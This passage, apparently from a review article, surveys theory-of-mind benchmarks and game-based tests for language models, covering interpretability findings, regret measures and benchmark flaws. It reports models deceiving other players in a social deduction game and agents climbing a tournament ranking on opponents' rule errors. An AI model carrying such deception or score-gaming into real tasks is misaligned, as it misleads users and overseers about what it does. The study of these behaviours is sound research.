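DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview did much better on FANToM than the ordinary models. On ParaphrasedToMi, however, GPT-4o often assumed that characters knew about changes they had missed, while o1-preview often assumed that they had missed changes they knew about. o1-preview's high false-belief score therefore doesn't show that it had mastered the task.

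More reasoning didn't consistently correct this bias. When o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%. The full version of o1 improved from 37% to 49%.

ToMBench, from 2024, covers a wider range of skills, including hints, persuasion, faux pas and what a speaker implies by saying "some" instead of "all". It uses a newly written dataset so that models wouldn't already know the answers. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task.

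Melanie Sclar and colleagues went further in 2025 with a program that generates stories by varying who enters, leaves, speaks and moves things. On stories selected to be difficult for models, GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama 3.1 70B got none. Those models can still get many stories wrong, but these scores don't measure how often they would fail on ordinary ones.

### Do reasoning models cope with small changes?

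De Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have learned the published ones during training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself, and the model must say what he believes is in the box. Each story was worth one point, with half a point for a partly correct answer.

The table separates out four stories in which the character could see the object because it was in a transparent container or on top of something.

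| Model | Ten other stories | Four stories with the object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 |

The two Claude rows make the most useful comparison because they show the same model with and without reasoning. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the ability to solve the problem, and that reasoning mainly helps it find the right answer more consistently.

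In one of the four stories that the models got wrong, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task", and it answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suspect that people solve the problem by picturing the room, where the flower would be in plain sight. That may be right, but the question is also somewhat unclear. Adu has a false belief until he sees the flower, so a person might reasonably say that he would look at the chest first.

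### Listing everyone's beliefs

A model can choose the right answer to one question and still be wrong about much else in the story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore had models list all the beliefs that matter in a story, including beliefs about other people's beliefs.

Bawatneh and colleagues found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowledge of an event that happened while the character was away. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model might say that Bob will look for the ball in the box, but also that Bob believes Alice thinks it is in the basket. Bob has no reason to believe that, because he never saw her move the ball.

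OmniToM contains 895 stories from ToMBench and 22,343 beliefs and facts. Its main score, F1, combines the share of a model's listed items that match the reference list with the share of that list the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.7% of the ordinary ToMBench questions correctly but had an F1 of 61.6 out of 100. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions, so the two tasks seem to measure somewhat different skills.

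In a second task, models received the beliefs and had to label them. They correctly identified whether information was private, shared by some characters or known to everyone only 56% to 75% of the time. Nested beliefs weren't harder to label overall than simple ones, which suggests that the main difficulty is keeping track of who knows what.

The 61.6 is better than it looks, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its own F1 was only 72.9 against lists that people had written for 21 stories. The scores also depend on which model judges whether two beliefs match. They rose by 14 to 19 points when Llama 3.3 replaced GPT-5 as the judge, although the ranking changed little. GPT-5 had agreed with human judges more often, so its lower scores are probably more accurate. Even so, OmniToM is better for comparing models than for measuring how much of a story any of them has understood.

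### Saturation, contamination and real improvement

A test is saturated when most models score near the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes between them. The Sally-Anne task is saturated. De Haan and colleagues tested five models on its first-order and second-order versions, and the only error was by Grok 3 mini on a second-order story. Parts of some more difficult tests are nearly saturated, such as the belief questions in MMToM-QA, which GPT-5.4 almost always answered correctly in Liao and colleagues' comparison.

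Contamination means that a model's training data included the test or something very like it. It can raise scores without any improvement in theory of mind, and outsiders can rarely check for it because companies don't usually publish their training data. New stories reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a model may have learned the pattern that a character who was away has a false belief. This pattern helps on the standard stories but can lead to wrong answers when the character can see what happened, as in the story about the flower.

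Newer models pass many new stories designed to break the pattern, which is the clearest sign of real improvement. GPT-3.5 failed many such alterations in 2023, whereas Claude with reasoning got full marks on ten of de Haan and colleagues' 14 stories. The study is small and uses a few versions of the same ideas, so it is better evidence that models have improved than of how much.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the story with a one-round word game, so that a memorised story pattern would be less useful. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must choose the same word from a list without communicating. If one is a nurse and the other a pilot, and the words are "syringe", "cockpit", "uniform" and "water", the best choice depends on what the players know about each other.

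| What the players know | Best word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both know both professions | Uniform | It fits both players |
| The nurse knows about the pilot, but the pilot doesn't know about the nurse | Cockpit | The pilot has no reason to choose a nurse's word |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Water | Neither can expect the other to choose a word from their own job |

Both players are also told who knows what. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the 14 models, chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the others did so only about 20% to 30% of the time in the second. In the third, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Players usually failed in this situation because at least one chose a word from its own profession.

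Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the game's ten scenarios, which may have given it an advantage because it was choosing among words it associates with each job. None of these studies tested models released in late 2026, so the scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

### What happens inside a model that passes?

Researchers can partly distinguish a model's use of memorised patterns from its use of a general method by examining its internal calculations. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) takes this approach, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model with 48 layers and 40 attention heads in each layer. An attention head brings information from earlier parts of the text to the word the model is processing.

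Sahin and colleagues used pairs of stories with the same answer but a different relation between belief and reality.

| | Truck starts on | Owner moves it to | Does Alice know? | Where will Alice go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | Elm Avenue | Juniper Lane | No | Elm Avenue |
| Story 2 | Juniper Lane | Elm Avenue | Yes | Elm Avenue |

They ran the model on both stories, then ran it on Story 2 again with the output of one attention head replaced by that head's output from Story 1. A head that carries only the answer should change nothing, because the answer is Elm Avenue in both stories. But a head that carries the information "her belief is out of date" should push the model towards Juniper Lane, where the truck started in Story 2. Juniper Lane isn't the right answer to either story, so copying the answer from Story 1 can't produce this effect.

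For each of the 1,920 heads, they calculated

$$s = \big(f^{*}(\text{alternative}) - f^{*}(\text{correct})\big) - \big(f(\text{alternative}) - f(\text{correct})\big)$$

where $f$ is the score the model gives an answer before the replacement and $f^{*}$ is the score afterwards. A positive $s$ means that the replacement moved the model towards the predicted alternative. They also used pairs in which only the answer changed, and pairs in which both the answer and the relation to reality changed.

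The heads that responded to a mismatch between belief and reality were mostly in layers 29 to 35. The heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46, and the two groups overlapped only slightly. When the mismatch and the answer both changed, adding the two sets of scores predicted the heads' combined effects with a correlation of 0.98. Gemma 2 27B, a model from another company, showed a similar division.

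### The same heads work on photographs and code

Sahin and colleagues then tested two versions of the task that don't require reasoning about minds. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the truck is in the picture. The other is a short Python program in which changing an item in the list `a` leaves `b` unchanged if `b` was created with `b = a.copy()`, but also changes `b` if it was created with `b = a`, because both names then refer to the same list.

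Mostly the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks. The heads' effects correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

A correlation doesn't prove that the heads do the same job, so the researchers also tried to transfer the signal. They measured how the outputs of 22 mismatch heads differed between up-to-date and outdated cases in one task, then added that difference to the same heads' outputs during a second task. The table gives the effect on the model's answers as a percentage of the effect of the second task's own signal.

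| Source of the signal | Effect on belief stories | Effect on photograph stories | Effect on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 68% | 36% |
| Photographs | 111% | 100% | 39% |
| Code | 75% | 23% | 100% |

A signal from photographs changed answers about Alice's belief slightly more than the signal from beliefs did. Shuffling the signal among the 22 heads almost eliminated the effect. Transfer to the other two tasks was weaker, so the mechanism is only partly shared.

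The mismatch signal seems to direct the later heads' attention. On false-belief stories, 26 of the retrieval heads normally attended mostly to the truck's old location. When Sahin and colleagues subtracted the signal, these heads attended more to the current location. Adding the signal to true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

Memorised stories about people who leave rooms can't easily explain these results, because such stories wouldn't help with Python. But the experiment used only three story templates and two older models, with one change per story and no nested beliefs. Sahin and colleagues accept that the models might be using a very abstract template. They also point out that failing to find belief-specific heads doesn't show that none exist.

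Another limit is that the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at the last word of the prompt, after the model had processed the whole story. By then, the model may already have computed whether Alice saw the truck move, and any processing specific to minds could have happened during that earlier computation.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how models keep track of what several characters believe. In its stories, Bob might fill one container with beer and Carla another with coffee. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't have seen it being filled.

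Prakash and colleagues found that the model numbers each character, object and drink by order of appearance. It stores the numbers for Carla and her container with the number for her drink. When a question mentions Carla and the container, the model uses their numbers to find the drink's number, then uses that to retrieve the word "coffee". The researchers call each of these steps a lookback.

In one experiment on Llama 3 70B, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with its state from a different story, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink. When they copied the state from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in its own story, because the copied state specified which drink to retrieve rather than the word "tea". When they copied it from layers after 56, the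 model answered "tea", because by those layers it had already retrieved the word from the other story.

If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another lookback to add her actions to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues are less certain exactly what information this step carries. They tested only 80 stories, all of which the model answered correctly, so their results don't explain why it fails on others.

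The two studies fit together. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch signal determines whether the model should retrieve the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves it.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that matter most for false-belief tasks. Changing no more than about 0.003% of the parameters in Llama 3 8B lowered its average score from 61.7% to 49.0%, while random changes had no such effect.

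Changing these parameters also made models worse at copying text and, in most cases, at a general knowledge test, so the parameters are not specific to theory of mind. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models represent word order, which they need for almost everything. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B, accuracy on one kind of false-belief story rose from 87.5% to 96.0%, while accuracy on most of the control stories fell. Jamba, which represents word order differently, showed no overall decline.

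### Does passing the test mean having theory of mind?

If theory of mind means correctly predicting what others believe or will do, which Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, recent models have a good deal of it, at least for short stories. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) found that even GPT-4 matched adults overall on questions about nested beliefs and beat them at the sixth order. Prakash and colleagues' results also suggest that models can reach answers by a systematic procedure rather than recalling a similar story.

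Keller and Eisenmann defend this view against the objection that models only learn to predict the next word. A simple training goal can produce complicated abilities, so we can't infer from the goal what a model has learned in order to meet it. The use of general-purpose parts isn't a decisive objection either, because a person who used ordinary memory to keep track of what Alice had seen would still be keeping track of it.

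However, a test designed for people may measure something else in a model. De Haan and colleagues cite a standard from psychology that no process simpler than theory of mind should be enough to pass such a test. Sahin and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether false-belief stories meet this standard, because a mismatch detector that also handles outdated photographs and Python code seems to do much of the processing. In people, a region near the back of the brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which many researchers take as a sign of more specialised processing.

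*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends studying models as researchers study animals, by testing simpler explanations such as associative learning and building a case from several kinds of evidence. This seems right, because a model can have one ability but lack another that normally accompanies it in people. Gemma 3 27B, for example, was good at listing beliefs but poor at answering questions about the same stories. Passing a test that uses new stories and proper controls is therefore good evidence that a model can track who knows what in a short text, but much weaker evidence that it understands desires and intentions or will use this information when it has to act.

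Better tests could use the differences between beliefs and photographs. If someone phones Alice to say that the truck has moved, her belief will probably change, but a photograph won't. Her belief may also stay the same if she thinks the caller is lying. To predict what she will do, a model needs to know how people weigh evidence as well as whether a belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues haven't yet tested stories in which a character receives several pieces of news, some of them false.

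## Do agents act on what they know about others?

An agent can know what someone else believes and still not act on it. Robot A might answer correctly that B's map still shows a trolley by the south wall, then turn north into B's path. A would get full marks on a written test, which checks only the answer. Riemer and colleagues call most theory-of-mind tests for language models "broken" for this reason. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who correctly predicts what a partner will do will also use the prediction, but this can't safely be assumed of a language model.

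### Prediction loss and regret

Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by how far an agent's predictions are from what its partner did. Over $T$ rounds, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(b_1,\dots,b_T),\ \phi(\hat b_1,\dots,\hat b_T)\big)$$

where $b_t$ is the partner's action in round $t$ and $\hat b_t$ is the agent's prediction of it. The function $\phi$ selects what to compare, which can be the actions themselves or something behind them, such as a goal or a belief, and $D$ measures the difference. In their experiments, the loss is simply the percentage of moves that the agent predicted wrongly.

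They measure functional theory of mind by regret:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(r^{*}_t - r_t\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the agent earned in round $t$, and $r^{*}_t$ is the reward the best response to this partner would have earned. The formula doesn't include predictions, so an agent can score perfectly without making any.

The two measures gave different results in a simple game. A language model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, such as Rock. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. The best response to Rock is always Paper, which earns 1 point per round. A player who chooses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round.

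| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Small table-based learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama-2 70B correctly predicted its opponent's next move almost every time, but still did about as badly as a random player. To do better, it only had to play the move that beats the one it predicted. With that strategy, the 3.2% of predictions that were wrong would have led to ties or losses, which are on average 1.5 points worse than a win. The average shortfall from always winning would have been 3.2% of 1.5, or 0.048 points, which is the figure in the table.

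The early models in these experiments tended to choose the three moves about equally often, which is the equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors. Like Alice's habit of calling two bets in three, this strategy is safe against any opponent, but it wins nothing from one who never changes.

The prediction scores are less impressive than they look, because after fifty lines that end in "Rock", a program trained to continue text will predict "Rock" again without modelling the opponent. Consistent with this explanation, the Chat versions of Llama-2, which had extra training in following instructions, predicted worse than the plain versions at every size but played better.

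Giving a model the right prediction didn't solve the problem either. Riemer and colleagues told the newer Llama-3 70B what its opponent was about to play, and its regret was still 0.238 per round. Regret fell to 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising the reward. The table-based program had even lower regret, though it had to learn both the payoffs and the opponent's habit from scratch.

### Acting well without predicting well

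The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by contrast, acted better than it predicted. Against opponents that always made the same move, its regret was 0.074, slightly better than the table-based program's. But when Riemer and colleagues asked it to predict those opponents' moves, it was right only 63.7% of the time. If it had acted on these predictions, its regret would have been 0.544.

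It did much worse in rock-paper-scissors against a tit-for-tat opponent, where the model has to play whatever beats its own last move. Its regret was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the table-based program. In Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, it did better than the program against the same kind of opponent. A model's success with one simple partner is therefore weak evidence of how well it will adapt to another.

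These models are all old. A more recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still reports that models' statements about others don't consistently predict the models' own actions. Some story tests now check for a similar gap. In one described in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), the model must judge whether a character knows a hidden fact, such as a defect in her groceries, and then predict what she will do next. *DialToM* (2026) found that models were very good at inferring speakers' mental states but struggled to forecast a conversation from those mental states alone. Forecasting was also harder because the models no longer saw the conversation.

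### Decrypto

In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) adapted a board game that consists entirely of word associations. They chose it because it requires no arithmetic, spatial reasoning or long memory, so there are fewer possible explanations when a model plays badly.

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve doesn't know. Each turn, Alice draws a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a public hint for each digit. Bob and Eve then guess the code separately, and everyone sees the right answer. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrongly twice or Eve guesses correctly twice. They win if they survive eight turns.

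Suppose keyword 2 is "ice" and keyword 4 is "ship", and Alice has already used "captain" and "harbour" as hints for 4. Now she gives the hint "Titanic", which fits both keywords. If she meant "ship", Eve could easily connect the hint with "captain" and "harbour". Alice would have seen this risk and chosen a different hint, so Bob should conclude that she means "ice". This requires him to reason about what Alice believes Eve believes, which is second-order theory of mind.

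Lupu and colleagues also built two psychological tests into the game. One, which tests for false beliefs, is based on an experiment in which children find pencils in a sweet box. Eve, played by a language model, first guesses the four keywords. Then, in separate prompts, the researchers reveal the keywords and ask what she thought they were before, or what a second interceptor would have thought. They count only turns on which her guess was wrong.

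In the weak version, any answer that differs from the real keywords is correct, and most models did well. In the strict version, the answer has to match Eve's earlier guess, and every model scored 10% or less. The strict version is hard because each prompt was independent, so the model had no memory of its guess and had to reconstruct four words out of many plausible ones. A second interceptor might reasonably have guessed different words too. The low scores show that the models' guesses were inconsistent, but they are weak evidence that the models couldn't represent a false belief.

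The perspective-taking test asks Alice to give hints and then predict Eve's guess. On nearly every turn, all the models except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would find the code, but she found it about 52% of the time. Lupu and colleagues see two failures. Alice seems to assume that Eve knows the keywords, and if Alice expects her hints to give the code away, she should have chosen different ones.

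What the models wrote on the first turn is better evidence of this than the gap between "nearly every turn" and 52%. On that turn Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Llama pointed this out, while the other models still expected her to succeed. Emphasising in the prompt that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. The gap doesn't prove the point by itself because, if Eve finds the right code half the time, it is usually her most likely guess, so a sensible Alice who has to name one guess could name it every turn. Llama, which predicted the right code less often, was also less accurate at predicting Eve's guesses.

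The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats in its abstract that reasoning models did worse on these tests than older models. But the reasoning models that produced the scores above, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, are now old.

### Replacing a human partner

Decrypto also has a small human comparison, in which ten pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B, which played Eve. Lupu and colleagues then replayed the same games with a different player as Bob, keeping the people's hints and Eve's guesses unchanged.

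| Player in Bob's place | Wrong guesses that counted, out of a possible 20 | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| The original person | 11 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% |
| Word-similarity program | 20 | 0% |

The comparison slightly favours people, because Alice could adjust her later hints to a human partner's mistakes but not to a model's. Most of the gaps between people and models are too large for this advantage to explain easily, though Claude came fairly close to people.

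The last row is the most useful for judging other tests, because it shows that testing a program only with copies of itself can be misleading. The word-similarity program matches each hint to the keyword that tends to appear in similar contexts and has no model of anyone's beliefs. Two copies of it, playing as Alice and Bob, outperformed every team of language models that Lupu and colleagues tried, but the program lost every game with a human Alice.

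### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared what more recent models say with what they do on the same tasks. Two or more agents move objects around a simulated 3D home. Each can enter only some of the rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet a bowl must go in, while only its partner can reach the cabinet. The task description doesn't tell them how to coordinate.

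At the end of each run, the agents also answer questions such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. The table shows average results for the four models with complete runs. The margins of error are based on about 40 tasks in each set, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Standard set: tasks completed | Standard set: belief questions right | Hard set: tasks completed | Hard set: belief questions right |
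|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard set, all seven models were much better at answering the questions than at completing the tasks. They averaged 45% on the questions, and none completed the same task on all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what their partners know but can't reliably use it.

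The standard set doesn't show this gap: both Gemini models had a higher rate of completing tasks than of answering belief questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The difference is probably due partly to how the researchers made the hard set. A coding agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, and for the hard set 90% of the examples were tasks that current models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This lowers the completion rate, but there is no reason it would make the belief questions harder. Every model answered more of them correctly on the hard set, so the questions in the two sets can't have been equally difficult.

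The low completion rates are harder to dismiss. Juneja and colleagues accepted a task only if agents completed it with all private information revealed to everyone. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were physically impossible even with full information. Models therefore probably failed the accepted tasks because they didn't get the right facts to the right partner. The check can't guarantee that every model could carry out the physical actions each time, though, and Juneja and colleagues want to separate physical failures from communication failures better for weaker models.

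They also read 40 failures and classified 37 as breakdowns in sharing or using knowledge. In seven, an agent passed on a vital fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part but didn't make sure that the teammate who needed to know about it had found out. In one failure, the only agent that knew the right table first messaged a teammate it couldn't reach, then sent irrelevant information to the one it could. Some of these failures look like poor planning as much as poor theory of mind, since an agent can know that its partner lacks a fact and still send the message too late.

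### Matching by accident

Two agents can also succeed together without either having thought about the other. Rocca and colleagues allowed for this in a word game in which a nurse and a pilot try to pick the same word. The game is about Schelling points, choices that stand out so clearly that people can coordinate on them without talking. Two players who choose at random from four words will match 25% of the time, but they will both pick the expected word only about 6% of the time. Rocca and colleagues therefore counted matches on other words separately.

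Each model played 90 games, covering every combination of ten pairs of professions, three states of knowledge and three kinds of prompt. When both players knew both professions, models sometimes reached the expected word by looking for one that fitted both jobs. The weaker models relied more often on such shortcuts, which stopped working when one player knew less. In those games, most failures came from the better-informed player, who picked a word that the other had no reason to choose.

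Prompts that told the models to reason tended to reduce accidental matches, but only the most capable models succeeded more often as a result. The weaker models wrote about what the other player knew but got it wrong, even though the prompt had given them this information. Frequent remarks about a partner's beliefs are therefore poor evidence that an agent understands those beliefs.

### Current models in a game of lies

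The best sign that current models act on what others believe comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a social deduction game similar to Werewolf. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games, each with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. The good players try to find and execute the Demon, who leads the evil team and kills somebody each night.

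In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. Its Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. A teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse him, because he was expendable and a good player might later be able to check his identity. The village executed him. A good player then used a special power to confirm that the teammate had been evil, and announced that the Demon's information had been real. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

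Suggesting this plan required more than choosing Paper, which Llama-2 failed to do. The teammate had to foresee what a third player would learn after his death and how that would change what everyone believed about the Demon. He then gave up his place in the game to bring it about.

Patel chose this game because it was striking, so it shows what GPT-6 Astra can do, but not how often it does it. The results across all games show rapid improvement. Astra, released in September 2026, was about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies a win rate of about 92% between the two. Patel attributes the improvement to better long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning. Theory of mind probably contributed, but the win rate doesn't measure how much.

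### Winning because the others break the rules

A win may not reflect any of these skills, and a ranking can be badly misleading, as the 2025 MindGames competition shows. The competition was meant to test abilities including modelling beliefs, detecting deception and coordinating under uncertainty, according to NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge*. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports that 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games.

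There were four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find the right words on a board. The third game was a three-player repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with discussion, and the fourth was Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles.

The organisers counted how many games in the final stage contained a rule error, such as an illegal clue or a vote in the wrong format.

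| Game | Games with at least one error | What happened after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | None recorded | The program changed an invalid move to "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | One retry, then the player forfeited |
| Codenames | 38.6% | An illegal clue ended the game at once |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | The program corrected some errors, but a repeated one led to a forfeit |

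The winning Secret Mafia agent among the smaller models made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them, and 61 ended with an opponent's forfeit. Games that ended early because of an error lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game, so many ended before anyone had much chance to lie or catch a liar. An agent could therefore climb the ranking by following the rules until an opponent broke them.

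*MINDGAMES* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failure comes before the halfway point, the ranking mainly measures how well agents survive other agents' failures. By this standard, the rankings for Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma are much easier to interpret than the one for Secret Mafia. However, the Prisoner's Dilemma has few recorded errors partly because an agent that produced nonsense was counted as cooperating.

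The role an agent draws can matter as much as its skill. In Secret Mafia, mafia players won more often than other players. One team's changes raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as a mafia member was already about 90%. An overall win rate wouldn't show this difference between roles. Several teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie as mafia members. Such a model might understand exactly what the villagers believe and still lose, and its win rate wouldn't reveal whether it was unable or unwilling to deceive them.

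### What is the scaffold doing?

Researchers often test a model together with a scaffold, which can make it hard to tell how much each contributed to the score. When one team in MindGames gave its agent a layer for remembering events and deducing roles, the agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on a stronger model's games, the same design won 45%. From the first experiment alone, the team might have concluded that tracking other players' roles is useless.

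A test can also contain a scaffold by accident. Juneja and colleagues normally keep advice on how to coordinate out of the private information in their tasks. When they relaxed this rule, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because the agents could follow instructions and no longer had to work out what their partners needed.

An agent may not need a language model to play well. One MindGames entry in Colonel Blotto was a network with 6.8 million parameters, far smaller than a language model, and it won 78.4% of its games. Language models helped train it but took no part in its decisions. It may have learned to model opponents, or it may have learned which divisions of troops usually win. To find out, we would have to test whether its choices changed appropriately with the opponent.

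*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) splits functional theory of mind into four skills, each with its own game: bluffing, converging on the same word, making and keeping promises, and judging how confident to be. Separate scores make it easier to see which skills a model lacks. But the paper's definition of functional theory of mind requires only that behaviour be consistent with having a model of others and using it. The word-similarity program's behaviour when it plays with a copy of itself might well fit that definition too.

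### Opponents and people

An agent's rating depends on which other agents are playing. One MindGames team reported that its trained agents had adapted too closely to particular patterns in Colonel Blotto and had come to defect every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The organisers have since released a fixed set of opponents, chosen from the top agents that rarely broke the rules. Future agents can play a balanced schedule against them, with at least 30 games of each kind, while the opponents' ratings stay constant. This makes results from different years comparable, but developers may gradually tune their agents to beat those few opponents.

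In Patel's games and Rocca and colleagues' word game, teammates were copies of the same model, so these self-play results are weak evidence of how well a model would cooperate with a different model or a person.

Most of these tests also lack a human baseline. Google DeepMind and the data-science company Kaggle run Game Arena, a public platform where models compete with one another. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced that the platform was adding Werewolf, to test communication and the ability to see through deception, and poker, to test how models deal with risk. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking in January 2026. Kelly writes that both models could spot when a player's votes didn't match what the player had said, and use this to persuade other players.

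That ability is useful, but the ranking only compares models with each other, so the best of them may still be a poor Werewolf player by human standards. In the Decrypto replay, every language model did worse than the people it replaced. Ten games are too few for a precise comparison, but they give some evidence of how models compare with people, which thousands of games between programs can't provide.

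### A test in the corridor

Designing a test for robot A shows what a sound test would need. In half of A's encounters with B, B was behind the fire door and did not see the porter move the trolley, so B will keep north. In the other half, B saw the porter move it and will turn south, towards a door on that side. A sees which of these happened. If both robots choose the same wall, A loses 10 seconds. If A slows down to watch which way B turns, it loses 3 seconds.

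| A's policy | Regret if B missed the move | Regret if B saw the move | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Always go north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow down and watch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Work out what B's map shows | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Riemer and colleagues propose a way to check whether a game requires agents to adapt. They take the best response to one randomly chosen partner and calculate its average regret when it is used with another. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents that never change their move, the average regret is 1 point per round. Here it is 5 seconds. But the calculation leaves out the cautious policy, which works fairly well with both kinds of partner. An average regret of 4 seconds would be better than that of a fixed habit but worse than that of the cautious policy. Only a result clearly below 3 seconds would suggest that A had used what it knew about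 B.

Even that result could come from a simple association, such as "when the fire door is closed, go south". The test should therefore include encounters in which the door is closed but B has a camera feed from the corridor, or the door is open but B is facing the other way. A program that has learned only the door rule will get these wrong.

If A does badly, the designers can find out why by repeating the same encounters and telling A which wall B will choose. If A still blocks the corridor, the problem is in its planning or its steering. They can also tell A only what B's map shows. If this fixes the problem, A had failed to work out B's belief. If A does well only when told B's route, it can't predict B's action from B's belief. In a separate run, they can stop A just before it moves and ask what B's map shows, so that the question doesn't act as a reminder in the scored runs.

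The designers should use several unfamiliar versions of B and report results for each separately. They should exclude encounters in which B breaks down, or at least count them separately, since A would otherwise get credit for passing a stationary robot. If A has a scaffold, they should also test A without it, under the same time limit. They should also have people steer A by remote control with the same information that A had. If these people also average 4 seconds, the test may be flawed.

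## Can theory of mind be trained in simulated environments?

The corridor encounters used to test robot A could also train it. In a simulator, A can meet B thousands of times, lose reward whenever it blocks the way, and adjust its policy after each batch of encounters. But reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that earns reward, so A will learn to work out what B believes only if no simpler strategy earns as much reward.

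### What must the environment contain?

The environment needs hidden information, partners who differ, and rewards that depend on adapting to them. Suppose B missed the porter's visit in a share $q$ of the encounters and will keep north, while in the rest it saw the porter and will turn south. The losses are the same as before: 10 seconds for choosing B's wall and 3 for slowing down to watch. The most that theory of mind can save per encounter is therefore the smallest average loss from always going south, always going north or always slowing down:

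$$\min\{10(1-q),\; 10q,\; 3\}$$

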